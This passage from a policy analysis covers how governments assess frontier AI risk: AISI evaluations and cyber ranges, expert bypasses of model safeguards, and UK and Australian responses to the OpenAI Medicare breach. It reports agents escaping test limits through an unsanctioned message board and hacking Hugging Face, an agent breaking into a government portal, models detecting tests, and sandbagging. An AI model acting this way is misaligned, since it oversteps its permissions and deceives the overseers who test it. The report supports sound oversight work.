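The strongest objection to this scoring is that nobody knows how likely new AI harms are. CISA told GAO that there was little historical data, and the British toolkit acknowledges the same problem. Once an estimate such as 2% is in a spreadsheet, it can look like a measurement, and people who never saw the original doubts may repeat it. A department that wants a larger budget also has a reason to overestimate the risk.

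Even if officials leave the likelihood box on a risk form empty, the government still relies on a guess. A minister who funds protection against cyberattacks before protection against faulty benefit payments has made a judgement about both risks, and nobody can check that judgement unless it is written down. If officials write 2% on the form, an engineer can object that the payment system has a manual backup, or that a similar system failed abroad last year.

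People often do not need to agree on the exact chance of a failure. The £3 million backup system halves the chance of a £500 million failure. Half of 1.2% of £500 million is £3 million, so the system pays for itself if the chance of failure is above 1.2% a year. An expert who estimates 2% and another who estimates 8% can both support buying it. They need to resolve their disagreement only if their estimates fall on different sides of 1.2%.

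Officials can also update an explicit guess as evidence arrives. Suppose they give a 90% weight to the view that AI agents rarely exceed their instructions, in which case the yearly chance of a £500 million accident is 1%. They give the other 10% to the view that agents often exceed them, in which case the chance is 11%. Their overall estimate is then 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 11% = 2%.

Several incidents like those of summer 2026 then come to light, and officials judge that such a series is five times as likely if the second view is right. The probability they give that view rises to (0.1 × 5) ÷ (0.1 × 5 + 0.9 × 1), or about 36%. The yearly chance of the accident rises to about 4.6%, and the expected loss rises from £10 million to £23 million. All the inputs are still guesses, and the factor of five is open to challenge. But the register can record the old and new figures and the reason for the change,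 so that next year's officials don't have to start again.

Asking for the likelihood of "AI changes the labour market" makes little sense, because the change is partly happening already and has no clear threshold. Officials can turn such a subject into a dated event, such as youth unemployment passing a certain level by 2028, or use scenarios instead. The *Chronic Risks Analysis* could have given likelihoods for some of the specific events in its AI chapter and left the slower changes unscored.

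Sometimes experts' estimates of the probability of a specific event range from 0.1% to 10%, and the decision to buy a safeguard depends on where in that range the true probability lies. If more information could narrow the range, the next step may be to test the AI systems before buying the safeguard.

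## Testing the models and sharing the results between governments

If experts disagree about whether an AI system could break into a hospital's network, a government can build a simulated network and let the system try. The reviews of 2023 had little evidence from such tests, and AI progress had surprised even the developers. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) traces the UK's testing institute to a 2023 meeting in Downing Street between Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Sunak announced the institute at the Bletchley summit that November. Now called the AI Security Institute (AISI), it studied more than 30 frontier systems in its first two years.

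### From a harm to a finding

An evaluation is a test that measures what a model can do, or how it behaves, under set conditions. Designers start by choosing a harm. For cyberattacks, the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* describes how staff work with the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber defence body, to choose scenarios that could cause serious damage. They then identify the abilities a model would need to help with each scenario and how much skill an attacker would still need.

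The next step is to build tasks that measure those abilities. The tasks that need the fewest resources are exercises that a computer can mark, and AISI had more than 80 of these for cyber security when it wrote the agenda. They are quick enough to run before a model's release, but they often miss what a skilled attacker could get out of it, so specialists also probe the model by hand. A cyber range is more realistic, because the model has to complete a long sequence of steps by itself in a simulated network.

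Each test design has gaps. AISI tests whether models will help criminals by sending the models many versions of questions about crimes such as embezzlement. Another model grades each answer as a refusal, an insubstantial reply or a substantial one. This measures how readily models answer, but not whether the advice would work. The test also uses only single text questions, so it would miss help that a fraudster gets through a long conversation.

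A model's test score means little without a human score to compare it with. People with doctorates or similar experience scored 38% on AISI's open-ended biology questions, and the best models scored up to 60% higher in relative terms, or about 61% of the marks (0.38 × 1.6).

For a minister, the most useful comparison is often between people who have the model and people who do not. AISI asked non-experts to write laboratory instructions for recovering a virus. Those with a frontier model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible version, compared with those who had only the internet. Odds are successes divided by failures, so their probability of success was less than 4.7 times as high. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 54% of the model group would have. If only 2% had succeeded, the model group's rate would have been 9%. The minister therefore needs both success rates as well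 as the ratio. This design measures marginal risk directly, because the internet group shows what people could already do.

Testers then run the model several times, since it may succeed once and fail the next time. They also have to give it good tools. In one AISI experiment, two weeks of work on the software around a model raised its cyber score by nearly ten percentage points. A low score may therefore mean that the testers spent too little time on this software.

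Finally, the testers record what they found and what the result does not show. Ministers can act on such a finding quickly. Anthropic unveiled Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, and on 15 April the ministers Kendall and Jarvis (2026) warned business leaders about the new threat in a letter, *AI cyber threats*. They wrote, as quoted by the law firm Wiggin, that AISI had found the model "substantially more capable at cyber offence" than any earlier one.

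### The Frontier AI Trends Report

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* was its first public account of two years of testing. It covers language models released between 2022 and October 2025 and groups the results under cyber security, chemistry and biology, autonomy, loss of control, safeguards and effects on society. The institute aimed to show trends rather than rank companies, so readers cannot use the results to choose a supplier.

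| What AISI measured | Earlier result | Later result | Main caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on cyber tasks at apprentice level | Under 9% in late 2023 | 50% in 2025 | Single tasks are easier than whole attacks |
| Success on software tasks that take a person at least an hour | Under 5% in late 2023 | Over 40% in mid-2025 | The tasks were clearly defined |
| Success on tasks a model would need to copy itself across the internet | Under 5% in early 2023 | Over 60% in summer 2025 | The tasks were simplified, and nothing was trying to stop the model |
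| Expert time needed to get round a model's safeguards | 10 minutes | Over 7 hours, for a system released six months later | This compares two systems, on biological misuse only |

The last row is encouraging, but AISI still found a way round the safeguards of every system it tested. More capable models were not reliably better protected. Capability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in how well systems resisted attack, and the effort a company put into its defences seemed to matter much more. A government therefore can't expect safeguards to improve just because models become more capable.

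The institute also estimated that the length of cyber task a model can complete was doubling at least every eight months. The five-month figure that Narayan gave Parliament is more recent, and the strongest models released since February 2026 have improved faster still, according to Woollacott (2026), in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Over two years, doubling every eight months gives eightfold growth, compared with 28-fold at the five-month rate.

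### The hardest simulated network

AISI wrote in the Trends Report that models still struggled with realistic attacks of many steps, but this was out of date within months. The institute's range The Last Ones simulates a small, weakly defended company network and takes a human professional about 20 hours to complete, according to Blockport's *Claude Mythos completes simulated attack, solves 73% of CTFs*. Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts* gives results for a later version and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that AISI concluded the gains were not limited to one family of models.

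AISI then built harder ranges with advice from the NCSC. The hardest, Zero Energy, represents a fictional company that does sensitive research, with stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Cracks the UK's Toughest Cyber Test in Five Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that experts took five months to build it and expected it to last for some time. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) announced that two OpenAI models had compromised it in every completed run. EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) gives the run counts.

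| Simulated network | Model | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview, later version | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 (an infrastructure fault stopped a twelfth) |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Results from a small number of runs can be misleading. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded twice as often as the first, but if the two were equally able, chance alone would give the later version a lead that large about 18% of the time (by Fisher's exact test, a standard calculation for small samples). The Zero Energy result is much more reliable. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs, which implies, with 95% confidence, that it would succeed at least 78% of the time under the same conditions.

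Those conditions favoured the models. AISI had switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more starting access than the designers intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) rightly concludes that the result doesn't show that a member of the public could use the released version to break into a real company. The result also doesn't show how the models would do against a security team. The fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, which might be long enough for alert defenders to cut the attacker off. Repeating the tests with defenders and the intended starting access would help to answer both questions.

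The low cost is still worrying. The median run by GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168, and the fastest about $50. At an assumed $100 an hour, a human professional would cost $2,000 for the 20 hours needed to complete The Last Ones, a far easier network. The model's figures cover only computing, but a criminal group that got hold of such a model without safeguards could afford to attack many companies at once. The NCSC responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026).

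### The letter to the prime minister

Two days before AISI published this result, its directors sent the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (De Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this was speeding up development. They believed, though they "remain[ed] highly uncertain", that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that no known method ensures that a model always behaves as its developers intend.

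Some of the letter's evidence on speed came from the companies, including two figures reported in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic estimated that AI led 26% of its research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. OpenAI valued its research agents' use in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, excluding shares. AISI can test a finished model, but it can't measure from outside how much work the model does inside a company. Nobody had independently audited either figure, though both may well be accurate.

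Burnham's office describes the letter as a briefing on growing risks. According to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), when the letter was released Burnham himself asked companies to be open about what they know and to work with AISI on new standards, and offered them independent evaluations of their models. He also set out four principles for an international agreement, covering human control, openness about risks, independent checks and public benefit. The government had already put an extra £500 million into measures that included model testing and cyber defence.

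A news report made the warning firmer. The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report, attributes to the letter the claim that AI improving itself without human involvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". In the transcript published in Byrne's *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), those words are Burnham's own comment after reading a passage aloud. The passage described how far the process would go as highly uncertain.

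The directors could have made their main warning harder to distort by replacing "could" with a term from the government's probability yardstick.

### The American institute

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology. It was called the US AI Safety Institute until the Trump administration renamed it in June 2025. CAISI makes voluntary testing agreements with developers, concentrates on risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, and assesses foreign AI systems. The administration also gave it the job of defending American technology against burdensome regulation abroad.

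In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. Britain's AI Security Institute lists the US government among the main recipients of its findings. It also reports weaknesses to developers, who can fix them before criminals find them.

CAISI's September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek compared three of the Chinese company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model scored highest on almost all of them. When CAISI used a common technique for getting round safeguards, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on the same DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted by attackers.

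These differences are large enough that a small change in method would probably not remove them. But CAISI has a duty to promote American AI, which gives it a reason to choose tests that American models do well on. The comparison would be more convincing if a government with no stake in the result repeated it.

### When laboratories run the same test

Nine countries and the European Union launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco in November 2024, partly to make such repetition possible. In December 2025 the members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The new name reflected a narrower aim of improving testing methods so that governments can trust each other's results.

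For the network's first joint exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested the same open-weight model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They found that seemingly small differences in method could change the results. Later exercises tested models in several languages, and then AI agents.

Laboratories can report very different success rates for the same model if they allow it different numbers of attempts. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving a hacking task on each attempt. One laboratory gives it a single attempt and reports a success rate of 20%. Another gives it ten attempts, counts any success, and reports 89% (1 − 0.8^10, if the attempts are independent). Both figures are correct, but the first is more useful to a bank that locks out an intruder after one failure, and the second to a bank whose attackers can keep trying unnoticed. A minister who sees only the percentages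 could easily conclude that the laboratories had tested different models.

Other settings also affect results, such as which tools the model has and how much text it may generate. In AISI's experiments, one model with better software around it matched its earlier score using 13% as much text. Two laboratories that use the same questions but different settings are effectively running different tests. Before comparing results, officials should ask for the number of attempts, the limits on each, the tools and the state of the safeguards.

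### Consent, suspicion and out-of-date results

Governments usually need a company's permission to test a closed model before its release. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. An institute that depends on companies' goodwill may also hesitate to embarrass them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes AISI as treading "a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. In *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026), a September letter, the chair of the science committee asked whether voluntary commitments were still enough or whether the government was considering a law.

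If companies refuse to share the models that worry them most, the published results will make frontier models look safer than they are. An institute can reduce this problem by publishing which models it asked to test and which it received. Open-weight models are easier to include because an institute can test them without asking anyone, as CAISI could with DeepSeek's.

Models can also recognise tests. Faisal reports that, according to the letter to Burnham, GPT-6.2 Astra suspected it was being tested in 85% of runs. Suppose a model suspects a test in 850 of 1,000 runs and behaves honestly in all of them, but hides a failed result in six of the other 150. It is dishonest in 0.6% of all runs, but in 4% of those where it suspects nothing. If it rarely suspects a test in ordinary use, the 4% figure is a better guide to how it will behave there.

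This matters less for tests of ability, at least when the model succeeds. GPT-6.2 Astra compromised Zero Energy 12 times, so it must have had the ability to do so. A low score on a dangerous task is weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger, because a model might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute found that some models can sandbag when told to, but it had not found one doing so unprompted in the tests behind the Trends Report. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model doing a complex task.

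Even a sound result can go out of date quickly. If the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every five months, the newest models can handle tasks about 2.3 times as long as a six-month-old finding suggests. Building a new range takes nearly as long as one doubling, so designers have to plan for models well beyond the current ones. Each published finding should give the versions tested and the date, and departments that rely on it should set a date for a retest. Findings that a model failed need retesting soonest, because the next model may succeed.

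Some harms do not show up in a test of one model. The September letter from the science committee's chair describes how several OpenAI agents escaped their test limits in July 2026 by communicating through an unsanctioned message board, then hacked the AI hosting platform Hugging Face. A test of a single agent would not have revealed what several could do together, and the testing itself led to the damage. Tests also cannot measure how many criminals will use an ability. Governments need incident reports for that, such as those behind Burnham's statement that the NCSC heard of more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

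Slower social changes also require other methods. AISI has found that more than a third of people in the UK have used AI for emotional support or social interaction. It could learn this only by asking people, and it would need to follow them over time to find out whether this use harms them.

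## From a review's findings to national decisions

Comparing the UK and Australia helps show when findings lead to action, because both governments had been receiving reviews of generative AI since 2023. By autumn 2026 the UK had a respected testing institute, a central AI risk team and two sets of scenarios, but no law on the safety of frontier AI. Australia's testing institute was much newer, yet in November 2026 its government announced a regulator with power to penalise AI companies.

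### Australia's guardrails, 2023 to 2025

The Australian government opened its Safe and Responsible AI consultation in June 2023, on the day it published the academies' report. It published an interim response in January 2024. In September 2024 it proposed mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings, which would have required organisations to test their systems, keep records and make sure a person could intervene. A Senate committee studying AI adoption reported that November and supported a dedicated law for high-risk uses.

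The government then set the guardrails aside in its National AI Plan of December 2025, which relied mainly on existing laws and came 32 months after the academies delivered their report. It replied to the senators' report in April 2026, after about 17 months. The reply, the Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), repeated that "established laws remain the foundation" for dealing with AI risks.

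There was a reasonable case for this decision. Existing laws on privacy, discrimination and consumer protection already cover many uses of AI, and a government that writes detailed rules for a fast-changing technology may have to rewrite them soon. But existing laws mostly help after someone has been harmed. They generally neither entitle a government to examine a model before release nor require a foreign developer to report that one of its agents has misbehaved.

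### The Medicare breach

Six months after the plan came out, an AI agent broke into an Australian government website. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of official emails and text messages. OpenAI had asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of the company's public models, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare. It then turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a portal with figures on the country's public health insurance scheme.

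There the agent found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI later told Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, that it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records or personal information.

| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
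| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach internally | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff find the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its portal | 88 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and the National Cyber Security Coordinator know | 92 |
| 24 September | The government publishes terms of reference for a review | 97 |
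| 10 November | Ministers accept the review's recommendations and announce a regulator | 144 |

OpenAI was responsible for 83 of the 92 days before the prime minister's office heard about the breach, and the government for the other nine. The company also slowed the last stage by writing to a mailbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at Services Australia noticed the message for almost 36 hours, and the weekend came before staff began to check it.

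A legal deadline for reporting would have removed only part of the delay. If OpenAI discovered the breach on 12 August and the law had required it to report within 72 hours, the government would have heard by 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before the discovery.

Only monitoring the agents as they work can shorten that first period. OpenAI found the breach by reviewing billions of old training and test runs. Its apology, *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), published on 28 September, begins the account of the discovery with the July incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the platform Hugging Face. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry in October that staff could now stop training if a model went online in ways it should not. He also said that OpenAI would support mandatory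 reporting, according to Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026).

### Forty-seven days of review

PM&C's *Terms of Reference* put the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) in charge of the review. It worked with the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's electronic intelligence and cyber agency), the Australian AI Safety Institute and Services Australia. Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) adds the government's Office of AI to the list. The team had to examine five subjects:

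- what companies and agencies should have to report, and to whom
- how government bodies share information and pass a problem upwards
- what AI firms should do during an incident
- whether existing laws and penalties deter such incidents
- how departments can protect their networks

All these bodies belong to the government, and Services Australia was responsible for the portal and had left OpenAI's email unread. Insiders could get the records quickly, which mattered in a review that took less than seven weeks, but they also had reasons to be gentle with one another. An outside member with access to the same records would have made the result easier to trust without adding much time.

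PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* described OpenAI's first disclosure as inadequate in both timing and method, but its later cooperation as constructive. The review also found that the government's procedures worked for malicious cyberattacks but not for novel incidents of this kind. Staff were unsure whether the breach was new in any important way, so nobody considered early on what it meant for policy.

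The review made 18 recommendations, and several commit the government to very little. One is to "consider" mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents within a set time. Another is to explore secondments and staff exchanges with AI companies. A third is to encourage those companies to set up research and safety work in Australia, so that the government has more leverage over them.

Australian ministers promised more than this. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the regulator would be able to penalise companies that breach safety duties, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cyber incidents to the government rapidly. The AI Safety Institute would carry out the checks. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that the duties would apply to every frontier AI company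 that wants to operate in Australia, although ministers had not decided the size of the penalties. By contrast, British ministers had accepted all of Vallance's recommendations but then often promised less than he recommended.

The size of the penalties matters a lot because the government did not discover the breach itself. Suppose reporting an incident costs a company A$5 million in lost business, and there is a 5% chance that anyone else will find out if it keeps quiet. If the penalty is the only cost of getting caught, it has to exceed A$100 million (A$5 million ÷ 0.05) before reporting becomes cheaper. If better whistleblower protection raised the chance of discovery to 20%, a penalty of just over A$25 million would be enough.

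The reviewers also raised the possibility of criminal charges. It was unclear whether the breach had broken any Australian law, and OpenAI described it as unintentional. Many offences require prosecutors to prove that a person meant to do something, which is difficult if an AI agent chose the method itself. The suggested "failure to prevent" offence avoids this problem, because a company would commit it if a model it had developed engaged in harmful conduct and the company had not taken reasonable steps to prevent that conduct. Australian and UK bribery laws already contain similar offences.

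Deciding what counts as reasonable is difficult because developers cannot yet guarantee how a model will behave. The offence will change little if courts accept normal industry practice, but companies may keep their models out of Australia if courts expect perfect control. The planned standards could help by listing the precautions a court should expect, such as monitoring agents during training.

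Secondments also need care, because officials who hope to work for a company may be reluctant to act against it. Britain has had a related dispute over a plan by Matt Clifford, who wrote the AI Opportunities Action Plan, to take a lobbying role at Anthropic while remaining chair of ARIA, a public body that funds research. In the September 2026 letter published by the House of Commons, the science committee's chair, Chi Onwurah, called this a clear conflict of interest and asked what protected the commercially valuable information that ARIA holds.

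### The British reviews

The House of Lords communications committee examined large language models in 2023 and reported in February 2024. Its ten recommendations included more computing power, support for AI start-ups, better skills and possibly a government language model, according to ITPro's *The UK government’s AI goals are being stifled by ‘apocalyptic concerns’*. The committee also wanted some regulators to have powers to investigate and punish, a legal review of liability, and common methods for auditing AI, according to techUK's *House of Lords inquiry report on LLMs released*. Its chair, Baroness Stowell, urged the government to act quickly against developers who used copyrighted material without permission or payment.

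The government replied that spring and kept its approach of having regulators apply the laws they already had. Since then it has made more progress on the recommendations that suited its plans for growth than on those that would place duties on developers. Computing power and skills became large parts of the 2025 action plan. Ministers still had no preferred option on copyright in March 2026, two years after the Lords asked for quick action.

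Liability rules have changed just as slowly. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights found that AI developers had far too much freedom to pass liability on to organisations that use their systems but are often less powerful and less able to prevent harm. The committee also noted that no single body coordinates AI regulation.

In May 2024 the Commons science committee asked the next government to name any developer that had refused pre-release access to its models and to publish the developer's reasons, according to a notice on wired-gov. Naming developers would have needed no new law and very little money. The same notice reports the committee's view that £10 million for regulators was "clearly insufficient" compared with the revenues of AI companies.

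On 12 October 2026 ministers announced measures on AI risk. The most concrete, described in the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026), extended two pilot schemes in which frontier AI had helped to find and fix over 1,000 possible weaknesses in government systems. Most of the others left decisions for later. The government would "explore" strengthening the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, "look at" how to identify and report near misses, and, in the coming months, give details of support for AI verification, which means checking companies' claims about how they have built and tested their systems.

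The next day, the Commons business committee questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, then representatives of four AI companies, and finally AISI and senior officials. Liam Byrne, the chair, said afterwards that officials had admitted the government "has still not decided how or when it will act" (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026).

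### Ten gaps

The committee took only 36 days to get from that hearing to its first report, *Guardrails for growth*, on 18 November. In it, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's arrangements:

1. There are no agreed definitions of acceptable harm and risk.
2. The government has no legal power to obtain access to models.
3. Nobody independently verifies companies' safety claims.
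4. Controls on training, containment and internal use before release are too weak.
5. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before release.
6. Companies do not have to report incidents.
7. The government lacks powers to restrict or halt a model's deployment.
8. Safeguards are too weak for releases that nobody can reverse, such as open-weight models.
9. People who suffer harm have inadequate ways to obtain redress.
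10. Whistleblowers have too little protection.

The Medicare breach shows why a government would need to close several of these gaps together. A legal right to test models before release would probably not have prevented it, because OpenAI's models entered the Australian websites during internal training and evaluation. A power to halt deployment would not have helped either, because the company had not deployed the model. Stronger controls on internal use might have stopped the agent, and mandatory reporting would have shortened the delay afterwards.

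The committee praised AISI but pointed out that it is not a regulator. Voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that a company will hand over a model, disclose an incident or act on a risk that AISI considers more serious than the company does. The committee suggested combining five approaches, each of which it considered too limited alone: targeted laws, a general duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights for individuals, criminal penalties for misuse, and international cooperation.

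The main argument against a legal right of access is that companies may share less than they do voluntarily. AISI's staff currently learn a good deal from informal conversations with developers, and a company under legal orders may hand over only what the law requires. Most frontier developers are also headquartered in the United States or China. A British law could make access a condition of selling in the UK, but a company might then keep its best models out of the country.

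In early advice to the prime minister on 12 October, a cross-party Australian parliamentary committee recommended that companies be allowed to train new models in Australia only if they give security agencies early access to them. This would give Australia leverage only if companies strongly want to train there. The committee also wanted independent experts inside leading AI companies to report safety findings and incidents, Xinhua reported.

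### From finding to action

| Finding or incident | What followed | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Australian academies' report, March 2023 | The government proposed mandatory guardrails in September 2024, then dropped them | 17 months to the proposal |
| Australian Senate report, November 2024 | The government replied in April 2026, relying on existing laws | 17 months |
| OpenAI's email about the Medicare breach, September 2026 | Ministers announced a regulator in November 2026 | 2 months |
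| Lords report asking for a review of liability, February 2024 | A Commons committee still counted liability as a gap in November 2026 | 33 months and continuing |
| Commons report on access to models, May 2024 | A Commons committee still counted access as a gap in November 2026 | 30 months and continuing |
| Hugging Face incident, July 2026 | British ministers announced measures, mostly to explore, in October 2026 | About 3 months |

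The table measures the time to an announcement or a reply, which is a generous definition of action. By early December 2026 neither Australia nor Britain had a law on frontier AI safety in force. Australian ministers plan to legislate in 2027, so no regulator there can yet penalise a company for hiding an incident. The British government normally has two months to answer a committee, so its reply to *Guardrails for growth* is not due until January 2027.

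### Did evidence or an incident change policy?

Australia announced a regulator while the UK was still exploring its options, even though the UK had more evidence. The UK had three years of AISI's test results, which its officials often saw before the public did. Australia had access to much of the same published research but did far less testing of its own. This suggests that evidence alone did not move policy. The most obvious other difference is that an AI agent had broken into an Australian government system.

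The Australian government had also had warnings before the breach. An official advisory, the Protective Security Policy Framework's *Cyber Security Readiness in the Frontier AI Era*, was online by May 2026, the month before. It told agencies that frontier AI increased the danger from old systems and poor security habits, and called the result a "vulnerability storm". The warning was accurate, but it did not include a plan for a regulator.

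The timing also supports the incident explanation, though it doesn't prove it. About 44 months passed between the academies' report and the announcement of the regulator. If ministers had been equally likely to make the announcement at any time in that period, the chance of its falling within the two months after OpenAI's email would have been only about 5% (2 ÷ 44). But AI became much more capable during those years, which made a late announcement more likely than an early one. If only the 11 months after the National AI Plan are counted, the chance rises to 18% (2 ÷ 11).

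Some facts fit that explanation less well. Australia was already developing national AI standards, according to the review's terms of reference. Parliament had also set up its AI inquiry in August, before the government knew about the breach. And Australia is unusually willing to regulate technology companies, so a different government might have responded less forcefully to the same email. Australia has had an online safety commissioner since 2015 and bans children under 16 from holding accounts on major social media platforms.

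The incident probably determined when ministers acted, but much of what they could announce came from earlier work. Officials had spent 2024 drafting duties on testing and accountability, so they did not have to come up with the idea of mandatory safeguards in seven weeks. Political scientists, following John Kingdon, call such a moment a policy window, a short period when a problem has attention, a workable proposal exists and there is political support. Proposals that are not ready by then usually have to wait.

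The breach added little to the evidence specialists already had. AISI had shown that models could carry out cyberattacks, and the Hugging Face incident had shown that agents could do so without being asked. The direct damage was small. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the immediate implications minor, and the data the agent took has since become public. But the victim was Australian, and a company had waited at least 29 days to tell ministers, which made it much harder for them to put off dealing with the problem.

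Governments that wait for incidents tend to regulate the most recent kind of failure. The guardrails proposed in 2024 would have covered high-risk uses of AI across the economy, whereas the 2026 plan concentrates on frontier companies, security and incident reports. A hiring tool that rejects older applicants unnoticed will not cause a dramatic breach, even if it harms far more people than the Medicare agent did. In Britain, the human rights committee's findings on biased profiling of prisoners have the same disadvantage, since no single event forces a minister to respond.

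A review team can make up for some of this by preparing proposals that a government could use at short notice. A draft clause on incident reporting, for example, takes little work to write and may save months later. Finding staff takes longer. When Australia announced its regulator, Prins Ralson, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the people to test models and investigate incidents would come from. If a review had answered this question in 2024, the country would have had two years to train them.

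### When the findings stay secret

On 10 November the Australian government released the 18 recommendations but not the findings behind them. Albanese suggested that national security was the reason. PM&C has since published the review, so readers can compare what ministers said about it with what officials wrote.

Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, told reporters that the report showed the country's existing defences against cyberattacks to be very good, and that Australians should have "an enormous sense of confidence" about that. The reviewers did praise the procedures for malicious attacks. But in the same executive summary they wrote that these procedures did not suit incidents like the Medicare breach, that agencies needed to share information better, and that the government should reduce its use of outdated technology. The public did not know about these criticisms while the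 findings were secret.

Secrecy also stopped outsiders from checking whether the recommendations followed from the evidence. Someone reading only the proposal for mandatory reporting could easily conclude that OpenAI caused the whole delay. The government's own nine days of delay became public on 23 November, when a minister released the emails at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Other countries, whose agencies may run similar portals and mailboxes, also lost time in which they could have learned from the first incident of its kind in Australia.

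Withholding findings can make people suspect political interference even where there is none. A month earlier, the government had been accused of vetting the parliamentary inquiry's letter to the prime minister, according to The Queenslander's *‘Political’ concerns after AI inquiry’s letter vetted* (2026). Publishing the original wording beside any requested changes would be the simplest way to settle such a dispute.

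Governments still have good reasons to keep some findings secret. A review of a break-in may describe weaknesses that agencies have not yet repaired. In October 2026 the Australian government had to take several websites offline and patch them after researchers used AI to find serious flaws in a common programming language. A list of the affected systems would have been very useful to criminals that week. AI also makes it easier to combine harmless-looking details from several documents, so officials have to consider what each passage could reveal when read with others.

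Companies may also be more candid if they know their answers will stay private, and a government that depends on OpenAI for the facts has to take this seriously. Publishing too early could damage a criminal case. But these arguments apply more to particular material, such as witness statements and technical logs, than to conclusions. Air accident investigators, for example, protect much of what pilots tell them and still publish the cause of the crash.

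The argument for withholding everything looks weak in the Australian case. The chapter on the government's own cyber defences takes up four of the 28 pages before the references. Most of the rest deals with reporting duties, relations with AI companies, the law and coordination between agencies. Officials could have published those chapters in November and held back the sensitive passages until agencies had repaired the weaknesses. In the meantime, a few members of the parliamentary inquiry could have read the full text in confidence and told the public whether the ministers' summary was fair.

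## From national reviews to international coordination on frontier models

A British or Australian law has limited reach over frontier developers based abroad, so since 2023 governments have also tried to agree on what the risks are, as a first step towards agreeing on how to respond. They have made much more progress towards agreeing on the risks than on the response.

### Three British papers and one declaration

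On 26 October 2023, six days before the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, the British government released three papers: its discussion paper on frontier AI, the security assessment to 2025 and the Government Office for Science's paper with scenarios for 2030. According to the government's press release, *Prime Minister calls for global responsibility to take AI risks seriously*, the discussion paper covered societal harms, misuse and loss of control. Michelle Donelan, the technology secretary, called the UK the first country "to formally summarise the risks presented by this powerful technology", although Australia's rapid report had been public since June.

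At the summit, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed on a joint text, published by the UK government as *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023).

| Subject | The British papers | The declaration |
|---|---|---|
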